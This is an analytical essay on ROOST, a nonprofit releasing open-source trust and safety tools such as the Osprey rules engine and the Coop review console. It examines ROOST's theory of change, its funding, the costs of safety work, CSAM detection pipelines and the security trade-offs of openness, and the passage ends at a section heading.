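# ROOST's theory of change: open-source trust and safety tools as public infrastructure

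## What ROOST is and the argument it makes

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that releases and maintains free software for keeping online services safe. It launched in Paris in February 2025 with money from technology companies and foundations. Its tools are meant for people who run social networks, games, forums and now AI products, and have to find and deal with abuse on them. ROOST argues that many smaller organisations cannot afford good safety software, and that organisations of every size waste effort writing the same programs separately. It wants them to share a common set of open-source tools instead, licensed so that anyone can use, study, change and redistribute them.

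### What trust and safety teams do

Trust and safety is what companies call the work of deciding what content and conduct an online service allows, and detecting and acting on the rest. It requires both rules, such as those about nudity or hate speech, and a way to apply them to every upload. *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* (2023), a paper by the consultancy Proteus Strategies for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls the work "as much a logistics challenge as a policy challenge". It divides the work into four phases that run in a loop: detection, enforcement, measurement and transparency.

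In *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, a talk prepared for the open-source conference FOSDEM, ROOST staff members Blaede and Bertucio ask their audience to imagine a world where cats are evil and platforms must keep them out. If a user uploads a cat photo that moderators have already banned, hash matching will find it. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and looks for it in a list of hashes of banned files. A new cat photo won't be on the list, so the platform also needs a classifier, a model that estimates whether new content belongs to a category such as "cat". Other users can also press a report button, which is the most basic method.

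Once detection has flagged an item, enforcement is the step of deciding what to do about it. A rules engine, which is software that applies an organisation's written rules to a stream of events, can act by itself where the detection is very probably right and the harm is severe. It sends other cases to moderators, who use an interface called a review console to see flagged items, decide on them and report them. They may remove the photo, push it down the feed or ban the account. For measurement, the platform logs its actions and studies the logs to learn whether its decisions were right and to train its classifiers further. For transparency, it tells the uploader what it decided, hears any appeal, and reports totals to the public and to regulators. By then, the users posting such photos have probably found a way around the rule, and the process starts again.

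In practice, the unwanted content includes fraud, spam, terrorist propaganda, the grooming of children, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing CSAM is illegal in most countries, and, as ROOST notes in its roadmap, US law requires service providers to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which acts as a clearinghouse. This duty applies to small forums as well as large networks.

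### The organisation

ROOST grew out of a research project at Columbia University. The Institute of Global Politics (2024), part of Columbia's school of international affairs, set up a Trust and Safety Tooling Consortium to survey existing open-source tools and work out how to get better ones. Camille François, now ROOST's president, announced the consortium with the school's dean. She was then a Columbia lecturer and had held research and safety posts at Google and the games company Niantic.

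The consortium became an independent body a year later, and ROOST launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, a meeting on AI policy that France hosted. ROOST's launch press release, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative to Provide Free, Open-Source Tools* (2025), lists its founding partners as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; the companies Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox; and the Knight Foundation, the AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute. ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, or about $7 million a year. François put the total at $28 million in *Launching ROOST*. After its first hundred days, ROOST reported $28.5 million "in funding and in-kind contributions", so part of that sum is presumably donated work or services.

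Discord has an unusually large role in ROOST. It is a funder, its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, chaired the board at launch, and it gave ROOST one of its two main programs. François still insists that ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization", and its founders include foundations as well as companies.

ROOST has three product lines. Osprey is a rules engine that Discord wrote and donated. Coop is a review console built on software that ROOST bought from the start-up Cove. The ROOST Model Community distributes safety models that other organisations have trained and anyone can download and run.

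ROOST does not supply content rules. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025) that "platforms still have to come up with the rules themselves". He added that content moderation was under suspicion and legal threat at the time of the launch, and an organisation that told platforms what to forbid would have been drawn into that dispute. ROOST also leaves out age verification, tools for end users, and new detection methods of its own. Leaving out detection methods seems to narrow the original plan, since Newton had listed classifiers among the things ROOST would build. It now depends on partners for them, even though it calls the detection of previously unseen CSAM "an urgent need".

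### Where the idea came from

The plan for such an organisation is older than ROOST. In early 2023 the Atlantic Council convened about forty people from companies, universities, civil society and foundations as a Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web. Its main report, *Scaling Trust on the Web*, came out that June with six annexes, the second of which was *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools*.

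For the annex, Proteus Strategies held five workshops, four of them online, then interviewed several experts and added desk research and data from the code-hosting site GitHub. About fifty professionals took part, from some of the largest platforms, many small ones, vendors, nonprofits and universities. Proteus called this "only an initial sample of perspectives", which seems right. Most participants spoke anonymously, the paper contains no count of who held which view, and people who attend a workshop on safety tooling are more likely than most to think it matters. The research is good evidence of what practitioners found frustrating, but much weaker evidence of how many services lack tools or how much harm results.

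A GitHub search using a few dozen keywords found more than five hundred code libraries for classifying content, but practitioners got little use from them because they could not easily tell which were good and had to adapt each one heavily. Proteus found open, general-purpose rules engines and review queues, but none made for trust and safety. Some companies were willing to release their own code but not to maintain it for outside users. The paper's example is Discord, which wanted to release its in-house rules engine and hoped someone would find a "steward" for it.

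Proteus therefore proposed a single hub that would list and compare the existing tools, maintain the donated ones and write new ones. The task force made this a formal recommendation, calling for an independent nonprofit, a "T&S Tooling Accelerator", that would develop open-source tools, obtain others from platforms and vendors, and pass them on free or at a greatly reduced price.

ROOST adopted most of this, some of it almost exactly as written. The Institute of Global Politics said that the vision for its consortium "originated in the Scaling Trust report". Discord's rules engine is now Osprey, which ROOST stewards. ROOST obtained a tool from a vendor by buying Cove's software. Within a hundred days of the launch, it also published a directory of existing open-source tools on GitHub.

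It departed from the plan in other places:

- The Atlantic Council paper used "open" broadly enough to cover shared services that run on proprietary software. Blaede and Bertucio state that tools "must be open source".
- The task force wanted the accelerator to develop policies as well as tools, and ROOST leaves policies to the platforms.
- Proteus thought the hub would need both technical experts and safety experts on its staff. In May 2026 ROOST reported many contributions from outside but had not yet hired full-time engineers for its development team.

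Some of the same people were involved in both the task force and ROOST. François sat on the task force, as did Eli Sugarman, later vice-chair of ROOST's board, and staff of Discord and Roblox. Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, helped fund the task force. Because of this overlap, ROOST's repetition of the 2023 findings is not independent evidence for them. The overlap doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, and several of these people had run safety teams themselves.

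### The argument

A theory of change explains how an organisation's work is supposed to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. ROOST does not appear to have published one under that name, since no title on its blog between the launch and November 2026 announces one. The argument described here is reconstructed from posts, slides and statements by ROOST's partners.

ROOST gave the shortest version of its diagnosis in October 2025, when it helped OpenAI release a moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's announcement, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025), states that "Online safety is broken today" and names three crises: one of transparency and trust, one of access and one of innovation. It barely explains them, but ROOST's other statements give more detail. On transparency, ROOST's homepage objects to safety as "a black box", a system whose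 workings outsiders cannot inspect, and on access, it objects to safety as "a luxury reserved for tech giants". On innovation, Blaede and Bertucio complain that platforms "reinvent basic functionality" when they could be working on the harms specific to their own communities.

The argument needs five premises to get from a list of crises to a particular remedy, and ROOST or its allies have asserted each of them.

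1. Small organisations lack affordable safety tools. The tooling is, in the words of ROOST's *Coop 1.0* announcement, "locked inside the largest platforms and out of reach for everyone else". The social network Bluesky, a launch partner, put the price of matching the established companies at "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars", a figure that François quotes.

2. Organisations build the same tools again and again, and the ones they rent can vanish. Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, told Platformer that engineers resented "having to build crucial safety tools from scratch at every company". Discord had rented, and lost its supplier when Twitter bought the start-up Smyte in 2018. An open release, ROOST promises, "can never be withdrawn or rolled back".

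3. Services can share the common parts while each keeps its own rules. Alex Feerst, a former head of trust and safety at the publishing platform Medium, told Proteus that services differ but are "not so unique that we need to reinvent the wheel for each one". Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, describes the resulting division of labour: "each platform retains its own governance and policy decisions".

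4. Openness helps defenders more than attackers. Bertucio, in *Open by Design*, argues that "visibility alone doesn't give malicious actors what they would need", because the public code does the detecting, labelling and routing while each platform's signals and decision logic stay private. That is a claim about limited damage. The claim of a positive benefit rests mostly on an analogy with cybersecurity, where many readers of the same code found its flaws sooner.

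5. The same holds for AI products. Surman and Bdeir, in *ROOST: Open source AI safety for everyone*, write for Mozilla that start-ups, nonprofits and governments using AI "lack access to even the most basic safety tools". ROOST talks about AI in other ways too, as a weapon for abusers and as a help to moderators, but those are points about platforms. This premise concerns the safety of the AI product itself.

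ROOST concludes that shared open tools will make more services safer. In its review of the year, ROOST (2025) said it aims to "reduce duplication, strengthen collective defenses, and raise the baseline for safety outcomes".

Some premises matter more than others. If the fifth is false, the case for online platforms is unaffected. The fourth could be true of some tools and false of others, since a review console reveals less about a platform's defences than a classifier does. If the third is false, there is nothing to share and the whole project fails.

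Even if all five premises are granted, the conclusion does not quite follow without the further assumption that services lack tools. Blaede and Bertucio state it openly: "The missing piece is tangible tools". The economic reasoning in the Atlantic Council paper points partly to a different problem, which is incentives. Proteus argued that a service does not bear all the costs of the harm that happens on it, and so may spend too little on preventing it. Free software makes prevention cheaper but does not change that incentive. A free review console helps a forum whose two volunteers want to moderate but cannot pay a vendor, but it does nothing for a company that has decided not to pay moderators. The forum also still has to run the console. In *Building Safety Infrastructure in the Open*, on ROOST's own blog, Rao acknowledges that "The more capable a system, the harder it is to run", and that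 a small team may have no engineer to respond when the system raises an alert.

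## Whether the market leaves small organisations without safety tools

ROOST's supporters say that the market for safety tools has failed, but they mean two different things. At the launch, François wrote of "a market failure around safety technology", which seems to mean that tools everyone needs do not reach everyone. Proteus, in its paper for the Atlantic Council, meant that services spend too little on preventing harm because the harm falls on others. Free software can fix a shortage of tools, but it fixes underspending only where the company wanted to act and could not afford to.

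### Shortage and indifference

The shortage argument starts from the economic idea of a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which its maker cannot easily keep anyone from using. Most people who benefit pay nothing, so private firms make too little of it. Closed safety software fits only the first part of this description, because a vendor can serve one more forum at little extra cost but can also turn away a forum that does not pay. The market therefore produces the software, but vendors have to recover what they spent on development, and the price they charge shuts out some services that would have used it. Givens, Ruane and Bhatia make roughly this complaint in *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group and ROOST partner. They write that the market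 "does not sufficiently serve everyone", often because tools are closed or too expensive.

Online services have reason to underspend on safety tools because they pay for them, while much of the benefit goes to others. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, illustrates this in *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), which models a service with 700,000 monthly UK users and a high risk of hosting CSAM. If the service checked uploads against lists of known images, it would make about 32 reports a year that police could act on. Ofcom estimated that roughly one child is protected from sexual abuse for every ten such reports, or about three children a year, and valued that benefit at £314,000. The system would cost the service between £33,000 and £150,000 a year. These estimates are rough, but the benefit exceeds even the highest cost, and it goes to children and to the police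 and hospitals that would otherwise deal with the abuse. DSIT's *The Online Safety Act* (2024), the technology department's assessment of the law's costs and benefits, gives "perverse incentives" as one of the government's reasons for legislating.

ROOST thinks that many of the services doing too little are unable rather than unwilling to do more. Its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. ROOST believes that a "much wider coalition of the willing" would report if it had the tools. That may be true, but the reporting figures can't show it, because they don't distinguish providers that lack tools from those that don't care or have little to report. Match Group, which runs dating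 services, told Ofcom that it found a negligible number of matches on services it considered relatively low-risk.

Practitioners in the Atlantic Council workshops also said that companies earning most of their money in English-speaking markets were unlikely to build good classifiers for other languages. ROOST's own software does little to fill this gap, because ROOST leaves new detection methods to its partners.

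### What counts as a public good

ROOST calls its tools public goods, and their code meets the economist's definition. One platform's use of Coop doesn't limit another's, and the licence lets anyone copy the code.

Most of the other things a safety team needs are not public goods. A server that is busy with one forum's uploads has less capacity for another's, and its owner can refuse to share it. A moderator can work through only one queue at a time. Support isn't a public good either, which is easier to overlook because ROOST's community provides it for free. A volunteer who spends an evening on one adopter's error logs can't spend that evening helping another. OpenAI's new CSAM classifier, released in November 2026, is also free, but OpenAI gives it only to organisations that apply and win approval, so it isn't a public good.

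On 9 November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open technology, added Coop to its registry. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), the alliance checked Coop against a nine-indicator standard, with criteria including open licensing, clear ownership, documentation, privacy, independence from any one platform, and how a project advances the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The registry holds more than 250 projects, including Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, and Coop is the first for trust and safety.

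The certificate should reassure a government or funder that wants to know who owns the code and on what terms. It is not evidence that the market would have undersupplied Coop, or that using Coop makes platforms safer. ROOST conflates two meanings of "public good" when it writes of "public goods that all should be able to use". The phrase is about who ought to have the tools, whereas economists use the term to describe a good's properties.

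### Tools that vanish

The case for premise 2, that organisations keep rebuilding the same tools and lose the ones they rent, relies heavily on the example of one start-up, Smyte, which scanned what users uploaded to its customers' sites for spam, harassment and other abuse. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and, according to Platformer, shut off customers' access 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Those customers reportedly included TaskRabbit, Meetup, GoFundMe and Quora. Twitter had told reporters that it had a transition plan, but later admitted that it could have given better notice, according to The Daily Swig's *Anti-abuse services said to have been terminated with no warning*.

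Discord was also a customer, and suddenly had to build its own safety systems. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and others had already built what Discord needed, but all in proprietary versions. His account is good evidence of duplicated work, at least among large platforms. Reducing that duplication depends on companies being willing to share their tools, and neither Snap nor Reddit was among ROOST's partners at launch.

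Smyte is an extreme case. The Daily Swig contrasts it with Google's news reader, whose users had four months to find a replacement when Google retired it in 2013. The only evidence of how often vendors disappear is an "initial scan" of market data by Proteus for the Atlantic Council, which suggested that other companies had bought as many as one-third of all trust and safety start-ups in the previous decade. A sale need not end the service, and Proteus did not compare the figure with that for software start-ups in general. The figure makes customers' worry look reasonable, but it does not show how many of them lost a tool.

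ROOST has since bought technology itself from Cove, a start-up that sold a moderation product to customers including the workplace-software company Notion. ROOST (2025) announced the purchase in July 2025, which philanthropic donors funded and the law firm Perkins Coie supported with free legal work. Cove's co-founder, Michael Dworsky, called ROOST "the best possible long-term home for Cove". Cove had designed its software to run as a managed service, so customers could not install it themselves. ROOST spent several months rebuilding it, then released the first version as Coop in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June.

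This solves the Smyte problem for the code, because nobody can switch off a copy that runs on an adopter's own servers. Notion stayed with Coop. But the purchase also took a vendor off the market. Customers that had paid Cove to run the software for them presumably had to start running it themselves or find another supplier.

### What small services could already get

ROOST's claim that enterprise vendors are "priced out of reach" for smaller platforms is too strong for some tools. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, sells software for detecting known and new CSAM, including a version that customers can host themselves. Thorn's *CSAM Detection from Experts in Child Safety Technology* lists Bluesky, Slack, Patreon and Vimeo as users. Ofcom found that membership of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles a list of known abuse images, can start at £1,000 a year and includes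 the list and software for matching against it. Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare also offer matching services, and Meta has released its own matching system as open source. Practitioners told the Atlantic Council researchers that most teams start by managing queues with general customer-support software such as Zendesk or Jira, but that it became awkward to use as their platforms grew.

Small services seem to have lacked a way to use these tools together. Providers of free tools for detecting new CSAM normally approve only applicants that can review flagged content and report it to the authorities. ROOST says that Coop is the only free tool that does both. If so, a forum without a review console could not get the free detectors either, and Coop makes them accessible. This narrower claim is better than the claim that small organisations lack safety tools.

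Not all vendors see ROOST as a rival. Cinder sells a platform for managing harmful content and expects to use ROOST's components in its own work. In *Cinder partners with ROOST for open source safety*, its chief executive, Wise, argues that online safety needs a mix of vendors and open-source products, as cybersecurity has. Cinder has an obvious interest in making this argument because it can build on the free code, but the arrangement makes sense. Some services will always prefer to pay for hosting and support, and Cinder can focus on providing those instead of building another rules engine.

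### What safety work costs

Ofcom also provides the most useful independent figures on cost, though they cover only hash matching for CSAM. It estimated that building a system costs between £17,000 and £339,000. The low figure is for a service that connects to a ready-made third-party tool. Ofcom assumed this would take an engineer about two months, with equal time from other professionals such as lawyers and product managers. For the high figure, it assumed eighteen months' work at double the pay. Annual upkeep is a quarter of the building cost.

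For the service with 700,000 UK users, the yearly bill of £33,000 to £150,000 breaks down as follows:

| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the system | £4,000 | £85,000 |
| Reviewing matches and reporting them | £18,000 | £55,000 |
| Software, hardware and data (the remainder) | about £11,000 | about £10,000 |

The part a vendor might charge for is thus at most a third of the total, and far less at the high end. The rest is mainly people's time. A shared tool can save engineers some time, and a better console may save reviewers some, but a free licence alone removes only the smaller part of the cost. Several companies told Ofcom that its estimates were too broad or too low, and Ofcom calls them imprecise. DSIT's larger-scale estimate points the same way. It put extra content moderation at £1.34 billion to £2.5 billion over ten years, by far the largest cost of the new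 law to business, although its summary does not divide that sum between software and staff.

ROOST's own evidence comes from adopters. Kyodo, a messaging platform with a team of six reviewers, had used a homemade system in which reports piled up without queues. Kyodo reports in ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) that it pays $260 a month to run Coop, "a 60% reduction vs. other alternatives". It reviewed about 5,600 cases in one week. In its first two weeks with Coop, it caught 19 threats to child safety that, according to ROOST, "would have otherwise gone undetected".

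ROOST does not name the alternatives used to calculate the 60% saving, and Kyodo's previous system was its own, so the saving is measured against something it might have bought. The $260 a month covers infrastructure but not wages. If all six reviewers worked full time at Ofcom's lower cost estimate for a moderator, they would cost about £230,000 a year, compared with $3,120 for running the software. Kyodo was already finding some abuse before the switch, since it reported to the American clearinghouse by hand "each and every time". Without a count from the weeks before the switch, or from a similar platform that did not switch, nobody can say how many of the 19 cases Kyodo would have missed with its old system.

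The other striking number comes from an unnamed adopter with tens of millions of users. In June 2026 ROOST reported the adopter's own estimate that its "annual safety tooling costs" had fallen by about 95%. In its November post on the certification, ROOST described this as a 95% cut in "the safety team's costs". A team's costs would normally include its salaries, so the November claim is much broader and the June one much easier to believe. The estimate also lacks a comparison group. Because the adopter is so large, its savings are evidence about the waste in premise 2, not about whether small services can afford tools.

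### When sharing pays

Some arithmetic shows how much adoption ROOST would need to justify its cost through savings alone. Sharing pays when

N × (C − I) > S

where N is the number of adopters, C is what each would spend a year going alone, I is what each spends a year adopting and running the shared tool, and S is the yearly cost of the shared project. Spreading the launch budget over four years gives an S of about $6.75 million. If each adopter saves $100,000 a year, ROOST needs 68 of them.

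Kyodo saves much less. If $260 a month is 60% below the alternative, the alternative costs $650 and Kyodo saves $390 a month, or $4,680 a year. At that rate ROOST would need about 1,440 adopters. These figures leave out labour. Ofcom's low estimate for a software engineer is £265 a day, or about $345 at $1.30 to the pound, so little more than one extra day of an engineer's time on Coop each month would wipe out Kyodo's saving.

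Nobody knows how many users Coop has, because people can run it without telling ROOST. GitHub statistics published by ROOST (2026) show that Coop had 2,057 unique "cloners", or copiers of the code, by mid-September but only 942 unique visitors, so automated systems probably made many of the copies.

Adopters will save different amounts. If twenty large platforms saved $300,000 each, they would cover $6 million, and about 160 adopters saving as much as Kyodo would cover the remainder. Most of the savings that offset the project's cost would then come from large platforms, which is slightly awkward for an organisation whose pitch is about small services.

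But the sum omits ROOST's main purpose, preventing harm. Ofcom valued the protection of one child from sexual abuse at about £108,000, or $140,000 at the same exchange rate. If Coop led Kyodo to protect a single child who would otherwise have been abused, the benefit would exceed thirty years of Kyodo's savings on software. Protecting about fifty such children a year would be worth as much as ROOST's whole budget. The case for small adopters therefore has to rest on harm prevented, for which there is the least evidence.

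The calculation also overstates Coop's cost by counting the whole budget, which pays for Osprey and the Model Community as well. But it leaves out volunteers' hours and the money Discord originally spent writing Osprey.

### Who keeps the tools running

Self-hosting protects an organisation if a vendor changes its plans, but the organisation must then do the operational work the vendor would have done, which is why Rao worried about small teams without operations engineers. Kyodo runs Coop on a main server, with separate servers for the heavier databases, and its team struggled at first with incomplete documentation and excessive storage use. ROOST acknowledges in its roadmap that the design inherited from Cove creates "friction for self-hosted adoption".

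ROOST responds by making the software simpler and helping people use it. For version 1.0 it simplified installation and rewrote the documentation, and its community debugged Kyodo's system across time zones. Kyodo's chief executive was delighted and reported that one problem "was fixed within 2 days". Better documentation helps every later adopter without further work. Personal help does not scale in the same way, and volunteers seem unlikely to provide it to 1,440 organisations like Kyodo.

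It is unclear whether ROOST's tools will be maintained after its first grants run out, in about 2029. Practitioners told the Atlantic Council researchers that nothing in trust and safety is "set and forget", and that they hesitated to rely on open-source tools whose makers might stop supporting them. ROOST answers that an open release is permanent and that a community can carry it on. More than fifty people have contributed to Coop, and ROOST has set up a Technical Design Committee of outside technical leaders to guide its design. An open release does keep the existing code available, but abusers change their methods, so a safety tool becomes less effective if nobody updates it. ROOST's roadmap, written before it had hired any full-time engineers, makes some of the later features depend on "sustained resourcing and team growth".

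The remaining concern is that ROOST depends on large technology companies for part of its funding, one of its two main programs, and much of the detection that Coop connects to. ROOST's response about funding is François's point that it is not a membership body for companies. It has since appointed its first board, whose members come from public policy, open-source communities and civil society as well as technology. The licence is a strong safeguard for the code because it prevents Discord from taking Osprey back.

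This answer is weaker for detection services that run on another company's servers. ROOST writes that all of Kyodo's safety data "stays within Kyodo's systems", yet its diagram of the installation shows Coop checking content through OpenAI's Moderation API. If OpenAI withdrew that service, Kyodo would lose the checks as abruptly as Smyte's customers lost theirs. It would still have its queues, records and reporting, and could connect another detector if it found one it could afford.

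## What can be shared, and what openness changes

ROOST assumes that services can share software while keeping their own rules, and that openness helps defenders more than attackers. Both assumptions hold better for some kinds of tools than others.

### Which tools suit sharing

In its Atlantic Council paper, Proteus sorted safety tools by how much they depend on the content they handle. A review queue is content-agnostic. It orders flagged items and records what the moderator did, whether the item is a death threat or an advert for fake handbags. A hate-speech classifier is content-specific, because it was trained on examples of what somebody considered hate speech. Proteus expected content-agnostic tools to be easier to share, since every service needs them. It expected content-specific tools to need more customising and governance, meaning that someone has to decide what goes into them,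 correct mistakes and keep them current.

Hash matching is only partly content-specific. The method of computing and comparing fingerprints works for any file, and Meta has published its method for photos, PDQ. The content-specific part is the list of hashes, in which each entry records someone's judgment that a file was illegal or banned.

Even simple classifiers need adapting. Many organisations that used Yahoo's open classifier for pornography, for instance, built their own adjustments on top of its output.

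### How Osprey works

Osprey, the rules engine that Discord donated, processes events such as logins and messages. Miller and Ayu describe how it works in *Osprey*, a post on Discord's engineering blog. When a user does something, the service sends Osprey a short record, called an action, with details such as the account's ID, email and IP address. Osprey runs the action through rules that safety staff write in a simple language based on Python. One example rule checks whether a person registering has the email address of a known spammer. If so, Osprey labels the account "spammer" and returns the verdict "reject", which the service has to carry out.

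Rules can also call functions that fetch outside information, such as a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a link is to be spam. Osprey can store all its results in a database. Investigators can then search these results for patterns, such as a sudden rise in new accounts, and write rules to deal with them.

In December 2025 Discord was running about 400 million actions a day through the open-source version of Osprey, with 2,288 rules and 99 functions of its own. It published only a small set of the functions and kept its full rules private. Some functions could not have worked elsewhere because they depend on Discord's internal databases. Five engineers spent months separating Osprey from those systems. A rules engine that is neutral about content can still be hard to move, and Miller and Ayu concede that "There is no one-size-fits-all rules engine".

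Bluesky provides the best evidence that Osprey can move from one platform to another. *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, Chang's case study for ROOST, reports that the network grew from about 15 million users in November 2024 to 39 million in September 2025. Bluesky's previous rules engine, AutoMod, had no visual interface, so analysts who spotted a new kind of abuse had to ask an engineer to change the code. With Osprey, analysts write the rules themselves. To connect Osprey, Bluesky's engineers fed it the network's stream of events, wrote functions for Bluesky's moderation actions, and built a receiver that carries out Osprey's decisions in Ozone, Bluesky's existing moderation console.

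Every day, Osprey now processes more than 45 million events for Bluesky and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions. The safety team produces 22 rules a month, up from 13. Chang thinks this suggests a more flexible and proactive response, which is plausible now that analysts don't have to wait for engineers. But Bluesky was also growing quickly and may have had more kinds of abuse to write rules about. Chang doesn't report how many enforcement actions were mistaken, or whether users saw less abuse.

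The case study is therefore weak evidence that Osprey made Bluesky safer, but good evidence that two companies can run the same engine with separate rules. Neither is a small forum, though, and both had engineers to do the work.

### One image on a small chat service

ROOST expects Coop, the review console, to be the first tool that most platforms adopt. Suppose someone uploads an image of child sexual abuse to a small chat service that runs Coop. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* describes most of what would happen next.

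The service sends the image to Coop, along with information about the uploader. Coop applies the service's rules, one of which might put any match with a known abuse image at the front of the child-safety queue. To find matches, Coop uses Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA), an open-source program from Meta that the service runs alongside it. HMA checks the image against a list of known abuse images from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). If nothing matches, the service may use a classifier from Google or OpenAI to score the image.

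A reviewer then opens the case. Coop can show the image blurred and in greyscale to make it less distressing, next to the user's history and any related reports. If the reviewer confirms the abuse, Coop files a report with NCMEC. Since version 1.0, these reports have automatically included IP address data. Coop also sends the decision back to the chat service, whose own code has to remove the image and suspend the account.

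| Step | Open code | Restricted | What the service supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Coop's rules engine | Nothing | The rules, and a connection from its uploads to Coop |
| Hash match | HMA | NCMEC's list of known images | Credentials for the list |
| Classifier, if nothing matches | Coop's connection to the classifier | Google's or OpenAI's model | A successful application |
| Human review | Coop's review console | Nothing in the software | Trained reviewers and a policy |
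| Report | Coop's reporting feature | NCMEC's reporting system | An account with NCMEC, and details of the user |
| Removal | Coop's message to the service | Nothing | Code that deletes the image and suspends the account |

Open-source code is available for every step, but automatic detection of CSAM requires permission from at least one outside body. A service that installed Coop today without credentials could review only what its users reported and what its own rules flagged.

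The service also has to put the steps in the right order. In February, ROOST recommended OpenAI's general moderation model partly for catching sexual content involving minors, especially the grooming messages that often come before images. But OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to that model, so once hash matching has flagged an image, the service's rules must send it to a reviewer instead.

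### Whether the parts are interchangeable

Interoperable tools can exchange data and work with tools made by others, so a service can replace one part and keep the rest. ROOST describes its components as interoperable, and Coop's storage fits that definition. A service can keep its analytics in ClickHouse or Snowflake, two widely used data systems, and switch between them by changing a setting.

Detection is also fairly easy to replace. Coop accepts scores from Google, OpenAI or the service's own model. But a score of 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another, so a service that changes models has to work out again which scores should trigger a review.

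The only reporting channel ROOST describes is to NCMEC, which is a limitation for services that have to report abuse in other countries. In February 2026, ROOST listed support for the INHOPE Universal Schema among its next features. INHOPE is an international network of hotlines for reporting CSAM, and its schema gives them a common way to label the material.

Bluesky replaced AutoMod with Osprey and kept Ozone. But in June 2026 ROOST wrote that its own two programs, Coop and Osprey, still "operate independently", although it was working on letting Coop's reviewers see what Osprey had flagged and send their decisions back to Osprey.

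The two programs don't share a data format either. In the published examples, Osprey's record identifies an account by the "id" of a "user", while Coop's identifies the writer of a post by an "author_id". An engineer could easily translate between them, but without a common standard, each pair of tools needs its own translation. Connecting ten detection tools to five review consoles could take 50 translations, compared with 15 if each tool translated to and from one shared format.

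Coop and Osprey use general web formats, which specify how to package a message but don't define the terms inside it, such as "harassment". A standard that also defined those terms would make tools easier to swap and records easier to compare. However, services would first have to agree on the definitions, which ROOST has promised to leave to them.

Adoption is another obstacle. Khan reports that unnamed "observers" doubted whether ROOST could set standards for the whole field without Meta, Reddit and Snap. A company can still contribute without joining, though, as Meta has, since Coop's hash matching runs on its code. Khan also warns that adopters could customise the tools so heavily that they no longer work together.

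### Free, open and available on application

ROOST's announcements cover tools offered on different terms. "Free" refers to the price, and "open" to what the licence lets people do. Coop and Osprey are both free and open. OpenAI's general moderation service is free to anyone with a developer account, but it isn't open, because outsiders can't inspect the model or run it themselves. OpenAI's new CSAM classifier is also free, but it is available only on application, which means OpenAI chooses who may use it.

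Some of these restrictions have good reasons. Proteus reports practitioners' warnings that abusers might recover the illegal images from a hash database, or study the hash function to avoid detection. The law also prevents most people from holding the images needed to train or test a classifier.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. That is a high rate for such rare material, but a service that reported every flag without checking would still make many false accusations.

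OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how it built and tested the classifier. ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier. According to the card, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, OpenAI has not tested it on video, and the share of its flags that are correct may be very different on real traffic.

For example, suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one lawful image in 1,000. If one in ten images in a test set is abusive, 99% of its flags will be correct. On a service where one image in 100,000 is abusive, it will raise more than 100 false flags for each correct one. Each service therefore has to choose a threshold that suits its traffic and number of reviewers. This is true even for CSAM, where services hardly disagree about what to ban, and it supports Proteus's view that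 detection tools need customising.

Outsiders can't easily check the makers' figures, because nobody can lawfully publish a test set of abuse images. François, Rao and several co-authors have described a "tragedy of first movers", in which these legal limits and the difficulty of evaluation discourage companies from being the first to publish results. In response, ROOST has Coop show a model card for every outside detector it connects to, with blank fields if the maker has disclosed nothing. ROOST also announced that on 10 November 2026 it launched a study of the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, directed by Rebecca Portnoff.

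### What attackers learn from the code

ROOST's response to the worry that abusers will read its code comes from Bertucio, who says that each platform's signals and decision logic stay private. That is true of Coop and mostly true of Osprey. A spammer who reads Osprey's code learns that a service could count the messages a new account sends, but not whether it does or what limit it sets.

ROOST's argument for openness depends on platforms keeping their rules private. Yet its case study prints a rule that Bluesky was using against T-shirt spam, which labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a high-risk country and uses a known spam domain. A spammer could evade it by registering a new domain. The harm is probably small, since Bluesky can write another rule quickly, but publishing live rules weakens ROOST's argument.

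The answer is weaker still for hash matching, where the published method itself detects matches. Anyone who has the method can test whether an edited file still produces a similar hash, even without seeing the hash list. Proteus found that some practitioners thought open tools were more vulnerable to attack, while others thought that secrecy gave little protection and that outside contributors improved the tools. Secrecy may also be losing value, since attackers now use AI to reverse-engineer defences, according to Rao. The best protection for hash matching is probably a second check that uses a different method, such as a classifier. Suppliers keep the strongest CSAM classifiers closed, so an open system depends partly on closed tools for its defence.

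### Shared lists and the limits on speech

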